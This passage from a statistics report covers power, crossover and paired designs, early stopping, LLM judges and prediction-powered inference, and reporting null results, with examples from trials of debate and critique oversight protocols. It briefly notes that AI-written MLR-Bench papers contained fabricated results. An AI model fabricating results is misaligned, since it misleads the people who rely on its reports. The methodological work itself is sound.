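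The size of the ordinal model's advantage is less certain than its direction. Howcroft and Rieser generated the data from an ordinal model, which favors that model in the comparison. They also simulated only 100 experiments per setting, so each power estimate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Their p-values for the linear model included a small-sample correction, while those for the ordinal model came directly from its software, and this difference may account for part of the gap. A team can check this for its own design by simulating data with no true difference, fitting both models, and comparing their false positive rates. The ordinal model can't make up for a shortage of raters, because differences in raters' tastes limit both models.

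## Getting more information from the same number of people

A team that cannot afford more raters can still raise power by reducing the variance of its estimate. Much of that variance comes from differences in people's skill and items' difficulty, and a good design cancels part of it. A team can also stop collecting judgments once the answer is clear, or add cheap judgments from a language model.

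### Having each person work under both conditions

Suppose a team wants to detect whether a new oversight protocol raises judges' accuracy from 70% to 75%. Each judge answers 20 questions, picked at random from a large pool. The judges' skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance variation in a 20-question score has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The variance of a judge's score is therefore about 10² + 10² = 200.

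If each judge uses only one protocol, the general formula gives 7.85 × (200 + 200) / 5², or 126 judges per group and 252 in total. In a crossover design, each judge answers 20 questions under each protocol, and the team analyzes the difference between the two scores. Skill raises or lowers both scores equally, so it cancels. The correlation between a judge's two scores is 100/200 = 0.5, and the variance of the difference is 2 × 200 × (1 − 0.5) = 200. The team therefore needs 7.85 × 200 / 5², or 63 judges, a quarter as many. Each judge answers twice as many questions, so the total number of judgments falls by half, from 5,040 to 2,520.

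For any correlation *r* between a person's two scores:

people in a crossover = total people in two separate groups × (1 − *r*)/2

Even if people's scores in the two conditions are uncorrelated, a crossover needs half as many people as a comparison of separate groups, because everyone contributes to both conditions. In an example from Lakens (2016), a comparison of separate groups takes 128 people, and a within-person design needs that many only if the correlation is −1, which hardly ever happens. The formula for converting one sample size to the other starts from the total across both groups, and it is easy to misapply. *The effect of aqueous extract of Iranian oak (Quercus brantii)*, a medical trial, started from 77 patients and a correlation of 0.2, and planned for 35 after allowing for dropouts. But with the effect and standard deviation it gives, 77 is the number needed in each group,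 so the crossover needed about 62 patients before allowing for dropouts.

The main risk is carryover, in which the first condition still affects people during the second. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of a placebo that appears to work because the drug taken before it has not worn off. Similarly, a judge who has read several debates may have learned to spot weak arguments and keep doing so when there is no debate to read. Randomizing the order cancels ordinary practice and fatigue effects, but not carryover. If the whole 5-point benefit persists, judges who start with the new protocol show no difference between conditions, and the estimated benefit shrinks to 2.5 points.

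Testing for carryover helps little, because the test compares judges who had different orders and so loses the advantage of the crossover. With 63 judges, it has only about 13% power to detect a 5-point carryover. The team could analyze only the first session, which carryover cannot affect, but the main comparison would then have about 29% power.

*A Power Struggle*, a study of deductive reasoning experiments, found no sign that fatigue or participants' expectations affected performance, and recommends within-person designs for such tasks. Short reasoning problems teach people little that they could carry over from one condition to the next. But a novice who has spent eight weeks learning laboratory methods from a model cannot unlearn them, so uplift trials usually need separate groups.

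### Matching items and adjusting for skill

Testing both protocols on the same questions, as in the paired design described earlier, removes chance differences in question difficulty between them. A judge would remember a question seen twice, so the team can split the questions into two sets. Half of the judges see set 1 with the new protocol and set 2 with the old one, and the other half do the reverse. At least one debate experiment used a Latin square, which extends this rotation to more conditions.

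Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured the benefit of evaluating two systems on the same sentences, using six sets of human ratings of translations. Evaluating the systems on different sentences raised the variance by 16% on average in one data set and by 181% in another. In the second data set, it would take almost three times as many ratings for the same precision.

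The gain depends on how strongly scores on the same item correlate. At the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, pairing halves the variance of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends paired comparisons because they add power without extra data. To benefit, the team has to analyze the differences item by item. If it compares the two averages as if they came from unrelated items, the interval will usually be too wide.

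When each person can work under only one condition, the team can test their skill beforehand and adjust for it with a regression that predicts the final score from the baseline score and the condition. This removes the differences between people that the baseline score predicts, reducing the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two scores. If the judges in the example first answer 20 questions without any protocol, the correlation is 0.5, and the required number of judges falls by 25%, from 252 to 189. A baseline test of 60 questions would measure skill more accurately, raising the correlation to 0.61 and reducing the number to about 158.

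Subtracting the baseline score from the final score is simpler than regression but works less well. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, subtraction doesn't reduce the variance, because the noise in the baseline test offsets the gain. At a correlation of 0.3, subtraction raises the variance by 40%, while regression lowers it by 9%.

The team must measure baseline skill before it assigns people to conditions. Otherwise, the protocol may have affected the measurement, and adjusting for that measurement could remove part of the real effect. The team should also choose the adjustment and the statistical test before it sees the data.

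### Graded outcomes and more informative items

Reducing a detailed score to pass or fail discards information. Miller shows that if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding each one to 0 or 1 triples the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. If a protocol raises the typical score by 0.05, the pass rate also rises by about 5 points, so detecting the same difference takes three times as many judgments.

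Recording only whether people pass loses the most information when few of them do. If performance follows a normal curve and a protocol shifts it slightly, detecting the shift takes 57% more people with a pass mark that half of them reach than with full scores. If only 5% reach the pass mark, it takes about 4.5 times as many people as with full scores. This is why Hong and colleagues also measured step-by-step progress in their laboratory trial, in which only nine people finished the core tasks.

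A graded score can rise without any improvement in the outcome that matters. For example, novices might complete more of the early steps with a model's help but still get stuck at the same difficult step. A team should therefore set the scale in advance and explain why intermediate scores matter.

Choosing items carefully can also reduce the number of judgments needed, because an item that two systems answer in nearly the same way gives little evidence about which is better. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested several ways to choose items using automatic scores and the systems' outputs. In translation, their methods matched the results of random selection with about 70% of the human ratings. Choosing the items with the most varied outputs worked best. Choosing items with the lowest average scores or the most variable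 scores was only slightly better than random selection.

If a team tests only prompts on which the models' answers differ, the result applies to those prompts, not to ordinary use. Suppose two models give equivalent answers to half of all prompts, and model A wins 60% of comparisons on the other half. Detecting A's lead takes about 390 prompts from the whole pool, but only about 195 if the team leaves out those with equivalent answers. A's win rate in the smaller study will be about 60%, although its score over all prompts is 55% when ties count as half a win. The team can correct for this if it knows what share of prompts it left out. Choosing prompts with an automatic score may also hide important differences. If the score measures only how similar the wording is, the team could discard a prompt whose two answers differ only in one false claim.

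### Stopping early

Some comparisons are clear long before the last judgment arrives. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, studied how to stop early without raising the false positive rate. Their fixed design collects 1,200 judgments and then tests for significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Their interim design collects 600 and tests the difference:

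- If the p-value is below 0.029, the team stops and reports a significant difference.
- If it is above 0.5, the team stops for futility, because the study is unlikely to reach significance.
- Otherwise, the team collects another 600 judgments and tests all 1,200, again at 0.029.

The threshold has to be stricter because each look at the data is another chance of a false positive. When two systems are equal, testing at 0.05 after 600 judgments and again after 1,200 gives a false positive rate of about 8%, while using 0.029 both times keeps it at about 5%. Ten looks at 0.05 would raise the rate to about 19%. Unplanned peeking is worse, because a team that keeps collecting judgments until it gets a significant result will eventually get one even if the systems are equal. The team can't choose the right threshold afterwards, because nobody knows how many times it would have looked.

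The interim design has slightly less power than the fixed design when both have the same maximum number of judgments. It gains power when the team uses the judgments it saves to make the batches larger. The next table shows this for a true difference that the fixed design would detect 80% of the time.

| Design | Power | Average judgments used | Average if the systems are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
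| Fixed, 1,200 judgments | 80% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Interim, two batches of 600 | 74% | about 890 | about 880 |
| Interim, two batches of 800 | 85% | about 1,120 | about 1,180 |

Wei and colleagues tested interim designs by resampling ratings from 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft. Their simulations used three looks instead of two, which required a significance threshold of 0.0221. Interim testing needed an average of 990 judgments to match the power of a fixed design with 1,200, or 18% fewer. With three times the budget of judgments, the gain in efficiency was about 27%. Most comparisons stopped early because the two systems were either close enough to trigger the futility rule or far enough apart to reach significance. This left more judgments for the borderline pairs. However, interim testing had less power to detect the smallest differences.

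Stopping a study early for futility usually leaves an inconclusive null result. If model A has won 51% of 600 independent comparisons, the p-value is about 0.62 and the team stops, but the 95% interval runs from 47% to 55%. The rule suits a team looking for a clearly better model. In a study meant to rule out a harm, the team should keep collecting comparisons until the interval is narrow enough. Stopping early for significance tends to exaggerate the difference, as significant results from small studies do.

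### Combining human judgments with an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model used in place of a human rater. It can compare thousands of answers in the time a person takes to compare a few, but its errors are often systematic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order among the known problems. Collecting more verdicts from the same model doesn't remove such errors. In the translation data that Gao and colleagues studied, 95% intervals based only on scores from one LLM judge contained the true difference about 30% of the time.

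Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses a small set of human judgments to correct a large set of automatic ones. For a win rate, it works as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of prompts with answers from both models, and choose a random sample of them for people to judge.
2. Have the LLM judge choose a winner on every prompt, including those that people judge.
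3. Calculate model A's win rate according to the LLM judge on the prompts that people did not see.
4. On the prompts that both judged, subtract the LLM judge's win rate for A from the human one. This difference estimates the LLM judge's bias, with the sign reversed.
5. Add the results of steps 3 and 4.

In symbols, if *Y* is a human judgment and *f* is the LLM judge's verdict on the same prompt, both scored 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins:

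estimate = average of *f* on the other prompts + average of (*Y* − *f*) on the prompts that people judged

Suppose 400 people each compare the answers to a different prompt, and the LLM judge compares the answers to those 400 prompts and to 10,000 others. The judge picks A on 62% of the 10,000. On the shared 400, it picks A on 61%, while people pick A on 55%. The correction is −6 points, so the estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

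The variance has two parts, the variance of *Y* − *f* divided by 400 and the variance of *f* divided by 10,000. If people and the LLM judge agree on 80% of the shared prompts, the first part is 0.196/400 and the second is 0.236/10,000. The standard error is the square root of their sum, or 2.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the human judgments alone.

The simple estimator relies fully on the LLM judge, which is too much when its verdicts are noisy. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a later version that gives the verdicts a weight, λ:

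estimate = human average + λ × (LLM average on the other prompts − LLM average on the shared prompts)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimator, and setting λ = 0 ignores the LLM judge. The best λ depends on how strongly the human and LLM judgments are correlated. Here it is 0.58, which gives 55 + 0.58 × (62 − 61) = 55.6%.

| Judgments used | Estimated win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human | 55.0% | 50.1% to 59.9% |
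| 10,000 from the LLM judge | 62.0% | 61.0% to 63.0% |
| Both, simple estimator | 56.0% | 51.6% to 60.4% |
| Both, weighted estimator | 55.6% | 51.6% to 59.5% |

The LLM judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is for the judge's preferences, not people's. The weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 600 human judgments alone.

Chen and colleagues show that, with a very large pool of automatic judgments, the number of human judgments needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two, as it does when a team adjusts for baseline skill. In this example the squared correlation is 0.35, so a study that needs 785 human judgments to detect a 55% win rate would need about 510 with the LLM judge's help. Gao and colleagues show that when raters score each system separately, the relevant correlation is between the human and automatic score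 *differences* between systems. An LLM judge that can distinguish easy sentences from hard ones, but not good translations from bad ones, would barely reduce the number of human judgments needed.

The method is unbiased only if people judge a random sample of the same pool. If they see only the difficult prompts, the correction may be wrong for the rest. When the human sample is very small, the usual test can also produce too many false positives. Gao and colleagues found that a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the observed differences at random, was more reliable in such cases.

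### Why a weak judge saves at most half

A judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct, when the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores is then at most 0.5, and no unbiased method of combining verdicts with human labels can save more than half of the labels, however many verdicts the judge gives.

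Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. The judge then makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. How much the judge helps depends on which answers it grades wrongly.

| The judge's ten mistakes | Answers it marks wrong | Of these, really wrong | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct answers marked wrong | 20 | 10 | 44% |
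| Five of each kind | 10 | 5 | 20% |
| Ten wrong answers marked correct | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Even in the best case, half of the answers that the judge marks wrong are correct, and only human labels can show which half. As failures become rarer, the best case approaches 50% but never exceeds it. In the worst case, the judge approves every answer, which still gives 90% agreement with the truth but no information about any particular answer.

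High agreement is therefore weak evidence that an LLM judge is useful, and it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that at 85% agreement, the judge's bias could reach 15 points in either direction for each model, so its verdicts alone can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 30 points.

In their experiments, the savings were usually well below half on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and came close to half in some cases on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. The savings exceeded half mainly when strong judges evaluated a much weaker model. Those judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on any particular model. A stronger judge helps if it is also better than the model it evaluates. If it makes half as many mistakes, for example, the limit on savings rises from one-half to three-quarters. The limit doesn't apply where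 checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

The earlier win-rate example falls outside the theorem, because the LLM judge's 80% agreement with people is far higher than A's win rate. But inconsistent human ratings also limit how many ratings an automatic score can save. Wei and colleagues estimated that only 23% of the variance in one set of crowdsourced translation ratings came from real differences in quality between translations. An automatic score that measured quality perfectly could predict only that part, so it would save at most 23% of the ratings.

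### When replacing people changes the question

An LLM judge's agreement with people also depends on which people a team asks. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one model's scores with two existing sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of three experts, but only 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. With correlations like these, a team using the judge to help estimate an average rating would need about 30% fewer expert labels, but almost as many crowdworker labels as without it.

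The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so random clicking doesn't explain the gap. Their ratings varied with the article being summarized but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's scores did. Using a judge 64 times larger raised the correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with crowdworkers close to zero. These results come from one data set and one family of models. The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, also saw one another's scores before a second round of rating, which may explain part of the difference between the panels. Still, a team that reports "agreement with humans" should specify which humans and check that their ratings distinguish the systems it wants to compare.

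When a study uses human judgments to find out whether an answer is correct, a model that is more accurate than the available raters may be a better judge. But when it measures whether people are deceived, persuaded or helped by an oversight protocol, their responses are the outcome itself. Suppose 30 of 100 readers believe a false argument. An LLM judge could correctly identify the argument as false, but its verdict wouldn't show how many readers believed it.

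A team could instead ask the model to predict how readers will respond, then correct its predictions with responses from real people. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is valid for this purpose, but it reduces the number of participants needed only if the predictions track differences in how people respond. The team cannot check this without responses from people. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, people corrected their judgments after reading debates, but weaker AI models did not. A team that used those models in place of people would have concluded that debate does not help.

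## Reading and reporting a result that is not significant

Even a well-planned study can end without a significant difference. The team then has to decide whether the null is informative or inconclusive, and the p-value can't settle this. The following procedure uses the confidence interval and a check of how the study ran:

1. Look up the smallest effect of interest that the team wrote down before the study. If nobody wrote one down, derive it from the decision at stake and disclose that the choice came after the results.
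2. Calculate the 95% confidence interval for the difference, using an analysis that accounts for shared raters and items.
3. Compare the two. If the interval includes any difference that matters, the null is inconclusive. If it excludes all of them, the null is provisionally informative.
4. Look for flaws that could have hidden a real difference. A serious flaw means that even a narrow interval does not make the null informative.

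### Two studies with the same p-value

The company that pays reviewers to check a model's answers would switch from critiques to debates only if accuracy rose by at least 5 percentage points. Here are two invented studies comparing the protocols. In both, each reviewer checks only one answer, and no answer is checked twice.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks under each protocol | 150 | 3,750 |
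| Correct with critiques | 105 (70.0%) | 2,625 (70.0%) |
| Correct with debates | 108 (72.0%) | 2,640 (70.4%) |
| Difference | +2.0 points | +0.4 points |
| p-value | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% interval | −8.3 to +12.3 points | −1.7 to +2.5 points |
| Classification | Inconclusive | Informative, if no flaw turns up |

After Study 1, debates could still produce more than twice the gain the company needs, or make reviewers clearly worse. The company can keep its critiques after Study 2, because even the top of the interval is half the gain it needs.

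### Flaws that can hide a difference

A ceiling effect occurs when people already do so well that nothing could improve their scores much. If reviewers in Study 2 had been right 97% of the time with critiques, no protocol could have added more than 3 percentage points. The result would have looked like an informative null however good debates were, and the company would have learned nothing from it about harder questions.

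The treatment may also have been weak because people ignored it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which covers trials of how AI affects people, recommends logging what participants actually use. The main analysis should still compare everyone as assigned, with a second analysis estimating the effect on those who followed their assignment. If the logs from Study 2 showed that reviewers opened only a third of the debates, and unopened debates had no effect, the estimated effect of reading a debate would be three times the measured difference, with an interval from about −5 to +7.4 points. The study would then be informative about the effect of offering debates to reviewers like these, but inconclusive about the effect of reading them.

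Inconsistent grading adds scatter to a graded score, which widens the interval and gives readers some warning of the noise. If 40% of the variance in participants' scores comes from grading noise, a study needs about 1.7 times as many people as it would with perfect graders. Errors in a yes-or-no outcome are harder to notice because they shrink the difference itself, as careless raters do. If the answer key is wrong for one in ten two-option questions, a true 5-point gain appears as 4 points.

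A result that is not significant is easier to interpret if the study also includes a comparison with a known answer. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well names fitted lists of related words. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. The researchers also mixed in names taken from other, similar concepts, which averaged only 2.72 and 2.08. If the first two averages had been equal, these low scores would have shown that the raters could still tell a good name from a bad one.

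### Equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, researchers reverse the usual starting assumption of no difference. They assume that the difference is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, and look for evidence that it is smaller. The usual version is two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* credits this method to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann.

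Suppose a team will treat two models as equivalent if model A's true win rate is between 47% and 53%. The team collects 2,400 independent judgments, and model A wins 1,212 of them, or 50.5%, with a standard error of 1.02 percentage points.

- **Upper test:** If the true win rate were 53%, the result would be 2.5 points too low, or 2.45 standard errors. The one-sided p-value is 0.007.
- **Lower test:** If the true win rate were 47%, the result would be 3.5 points too high, or 3.43 standard errors. The one-sided p-value is 0.0003.

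Both p-values are below 0.05, so the team can conclude that the models differ by less than 3 points. The larger of the two, 0.007, is the p-value for the whole procedure.

A result passes both tests at the 0.05 threshold exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the limits. Here that interval runs from 48.8% to 52.2%. A 95% interval is a stricter standard and occasionally changes the conclusion. If A had won 1,229 times, the 90% interval would end at 52.9%, inside the upper limit, and the 95% interval would end at 53.2%, outside it. The team should therefore state in advance which interval it will use.

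The sample size formula resembles the one for detecting a difference. If the systems are truly equal and Δ is the limit, 80% power requires:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *V* / Δ² ≈ 8.56 × *V* / Δ²

The first number is the one-sided 5% threshold. The second is 1.28 instead of 0.84 because the test can fail if the estimate is too far off in either direction, and each direction accounts for half of the 20% chance of failure.

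| Comparison | To show a difference under 3 points | To show a difference under 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against 50% | 2,379 judgments | 857 judgments |
| Two accuracies near 70%, separate groups | 3,997 per group | 1,439 per group |
| Two accuracies, paired, 20% discordant | 1,904 pairs | 686 pairs |

These numbers are the best case, because they assume the two systems are exactly equal, which real systems rarely are. Showing that A's win rate is within 3 points of 50% takes about 3,860 judgments if the true rate is 51%, and about 15,400 if it is 52%. With fewer than about 750 judgments, no result could pass the test, because the 90% interval would be wider than the range between the limits. A study with 100 judgments therefore can't establish equivalence within 3 points, even if the vote splits 50 to 50.

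Having the same raters judge many items raises the requirement further. If ten raters' individual win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 90% interval extends about 2.9 points either side of the estimate no matter how many items they judge, which leaves almost no room within a 3-point limit.

A team that only needs to rule out a harm can run one of the two tests. Showing that a new model's win rate against the old one is at least 47% takes 1,718 judgments if the models are equal. The smaller sample is justified only if the team chose the direction of the test beforehand.

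### What a Bayes factor or a posterior adds

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If the data are six times as probable under "no difference" as under "some difference", the Bayes factor is 6 in favor of no difference. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for equality. But to calculate it, the researcher has to specify a prior for "some difference", which describes how likely each size of difference was before the study.

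The next table applies three priors to the win-rate examples from the start of the report, 54 wins in 100 and 1,270 wins in 2,500. Values above 1 favor equality.

| What "some difference" means | 54 of 100 | 1,270 of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Every win rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 5.9 | 29 |
| Win rates follow a normal curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points | 1.2 | 3.7 |
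| The win rate is exactly 55% | 0.74 | about 5,200 |

A Bayes factor cannot be interpreted without knowing its prior. The first prior treats a win rate of 95% as just as plausible as one of 55%. Most of the win rates it covers fit the data badly, which makes equality look good by comparison. The resulting Bayes factor of 5.9 is, by a common convention, moderate evidence for no difference, yet the 95% interval for the same data runs from 44% to 64%. Under the second prior, which is more realistic for two similar models, the same 100 judgments provide almost no evidence either way. Under the third, they slightly favor a difference.

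A posterior distribution combines the prior with the data and gives the probability of any range of true values. It can therefore show how likely it is that A's true win rate is above 55%, which is the kind of thing people often hope to learn from a p-value. After 54 wins in 100, that probability is 41% if every win rate was equally likely beforehand, and 20% under the normal prior. After 1,270 wins in 2,500, it is below 0.01% under either prior. With enough data, the posterior depends little on which reasonable prior is used, but the Bayes factor can still vary greatly, as the table's last column shows. For a decision with a known smallest effect of interest, the posterior is usually more useful than the Bayes factor.

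Madsen and colleagues estimated a 0.99 probability that people rate the model's names above human ones, but they didn't state the prior, so readers can't tell how much it contributed. However, a simpler analysis without a prior also favored the model, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.65 points for its lead.

### When nobody succeeds

Safety studies sometimes record no events, as when no participant completes the dangerous task or no answer in the sample is harmful. If *n* independent attempts produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three).

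If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3.00/*n*.

| Attempts with no events | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 20 attempts, the exact limit is 13.9%, so the 3/*n* rule slightly overestimates it in small samples. The two-sided interval given earlier for 0 successes in 20 ended at 16.8% because it leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail. With one event instead of none, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

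The rule of three requires independent attempts. If ten people make 30 attempts each and nobody succeeds, the study has sampled only ten people's skill, and the upper limit on the share of people who could succeed is closer to 3/10 than to 3/300. The rule applies to one group at a time. If nobody in either arm of an uplift trial succeeds, the rule still puts an upper limit on each success rate, but the ratio of the two rates could be anything.

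### Treating non-significance as agreement

Researchers who want to replace human raters with an LLM judge often test whether the two differ and treat a non-significant result as evidence that they agree. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built 201 open-ended research tasks and an LLM judge that scores the resulting papers from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including clarity and soundness. To check the judge, they recruited ten experienced machine learning reviewers, assigned two to each paper, and compared the gaps between the judge's scores and the reviewers' with the gaps between the two reviewers. The differences were not significant on any criterion, and the abstract reports "high agreement with expert reviewers".

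Much of this design is sound. Reviewers disagree with one another, so their disagreement is a fair baseline for the judge. The researchers accurately state that the judge's gaps were "not significantly larger", and they published the human scores, so anyone can calculate an interval. But a non-significant test doesn't show how much larger the judge's gaps could be. Even if the gaps were equal, the judge would agree closely with the reviewers only if the reviewers agreed closely with one another.

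A hypothetical study with the same design shows how much such a test can miss. Suppose it covers 30 papers, and each reviewer's score varies around a paper's merit with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two reviewers will then differ by 1.13 points on average. Suppose also that the judge is as consistent as a reviewer but scores every paper 0.7 points lower. It will differ from a reviewer by only 1.26 points on average, because ignoring the sign of each gap hides most of a steady bias. The test would have roughly a 10% chance of detecting the difference between these two averages.

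A bias of that size is plausible. In MLR-Bench, the judge's average score for soundness was 3.73 and the reviewers' was 4.42. The judge's lower scores may have been justified, since it found fabricated results by inspecting the code, but the judge and the reviewers were not interchangeable on this criterion. A better analysis would set in advance how much more the judge may differ from a reviewer than two reviewers differ from each other, then run a one-sided equivalence test. It would also estimate bias separately and treat each paper's scores as a cluster.

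### Calculating power from the observed effect

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study had to detect the difference it observed. If this "observed power" is low, they conclude that the study was too small and that the effect may be real. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this approach "fundamentally flawed". Card and colleagues and the University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* both point out that observed power only restates the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to observed power of about 50%, and every non-significant result has less.

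The flaw is clear in Studies 1 and 2. Both have a p-value of 0.70 and therefore observed power of about 7%, which makes both look far too small, even though Study 2 excluded every gain the company cares about. Power to detect a 5-point gain correctly distinguishes them, at 16% for Study 1 and over 99% for Study 2.

Calculating power from the observed effect is also a mistake when the result is significant. Madsen and colleagues simulated their study using the difference they had found between the names, obtained power above 99%, and concluded that the study was well powered for this comparison. Their interval already implies that figure, because the estimated lead of 0.47 points was about five standard errors from zero, and any estimate that far from zero has observed power above 99%.

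Calculating power after a study is legitimate when the assumed effect comes from outside the study's own results, such as from the decision at stake or a body of earlier research. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites a 2024 warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues against extending criticism of observed power to every calculation made after data collection. It also rightly objects to treating calculations made beforehand as automatically good, since one based on an inflated effect is misleading even when made in advance. A later calculation can improve on the plan by using the observed variance or base rate, which matters when far fewer people succeed than expected, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. University of Texas at Austin's *COMMON MISTEAKS* adds that some retrospective calculations can help plan the next study but cannot describe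 the power of the current one.

A confidence interval can exclude an effect that the study had little power to detect. If only 93 of the 150 reviewers with debates in Study 1 had been right, the difference would have been −8 points, with an interval from −18.7 to +2.7. That result is not significant, and the study had little power to detect a 5-point gain, but the interval excludes a gain that large. The company should rely on the interval, because even a legitimate power calculation describes only what the study was likely to detect, not what the data exclude.

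### Contrasting a significant result with one that is not

Data Colada criticizes comparing subgroups by whether each one's result is significant, and the same criticism applies to any two results. If debates significantly improved accuracy on science questions (*p* = 0.005) but not on legal questions (*p* = 0.2), that would not by itself show that debates help more on science questions. Gelman (2005) describes seeing this mistake in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper.

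*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) uses p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 to show how misleading it is to contrast a significant result with one that is not. These p-values correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, which are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If the two experiments are the same size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either estimate, so the difference is just 1.08 of its own standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.28.

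Debates improved accuracy by 11.2 points on science and 5.1 on law. If each standard error is 4 points, the interval for the 6.1-point difference runs from −5 to +17, so the study doesn't establish whether the benefit depends on the subject. The same applies when one paper finds a significant benefit from a protocol and another paper on the same protocol doesn't. Readers should calculate the interval for the difference between the two estimates before trying to explain why the second study "failed to replicate" the first.

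### What a report should contain

Readers can classify a null for themselves if they have four things: the plan, the minimum detectable effect, the interval and the raw judgments.

The team should register its plan on a public site before collecting data. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that the plan include a single primary outcome, the smallest effect that matters in practice, and the minimum detectable effect. It warns against trying new outcome measures after the first ones show nothing. The abstract should state whether the study set out to find a difference or to show equivalence, so that readers don't take a failure to find a difference as proof that none exists.

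A report that gives a power figure should also give the significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a trial with 30 people per group, which has "less than 20% power" to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. That is correct for the 0.005 threshold the paper recommends for new claims, but at the usual 0.05 threshold the power is about 33%.

The raw judgments should come with anonymous labels for the rater, item and condition. Without them, nobody can check whether the interval accounts for clustering, combine the study with others or reuse its variances to plan a new one. Reanalysis matters because analysts make different choices. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research in which 74% of reanalyses in the social and behavioral sciences reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. For a null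 result, a modest shift in the numbers can move the end of the interval past the smallest effect of interest.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report safety tests for chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria cover automatic benchmarks and include stating which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, when the developer set those thresholds, and which results would have changed its conclusion. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that reports make clear what a study "does and doesn't have sufficient power to show", especially when the sample is small. McCaslin and colleagues accept that small studies can still be valuable if nobody overstates their conclusions.

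*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a sentence template for claims. A writer fills in the people and task, the condition they were assigned to, the estimated change with its interval, the outcome, the comparison condition and the study period, and then states how far the finding generalizes. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. For Study 2, the result might be: "Among paid reviewers of technical answers, assignment to debates instead of critiques changed accuracy by an estimated 0.4 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.5) in a single session; other models and harder questions need separate evidence." The template suits null results because the writer has to give an estimate instead of writing "no effect".

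### Are these demands too heavy for small teams?

A doctoral student with a few hundred dollars to pay raters would find it hard to follow all thirty-three guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines*. The paper concedes that some teams will struggle, particularly with registering studies, collecting several kinds of data and recruiting enough participants to compare subgroups. It still opposes a reduced version, arguing that the guidelines depend on one another and that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. It proposes templates, power calculators and training to make compliance easier, and notes that a comparable set of standards for open science took a decade to develop. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research.

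The reply is only partly convincing. A good interval can't make up for a badly chosen outcome, but it is still useful in a study too small to compare subgroups. Some items also take much less work than others. A team can write down one primary outcome and the smallest effect of interest in an afternoon, and calculating the interval and preparing a file of anonymized judgments take little longer. Subgroup comparisons with adequate power may require several times as many participants, and independent verification requires another team. A small team can reasonably skip those two and say so, but it has no similar excuse for leaving out the interval.

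### A model report of an inconclusive null

A report of Study 1 could fit in one paragraph:

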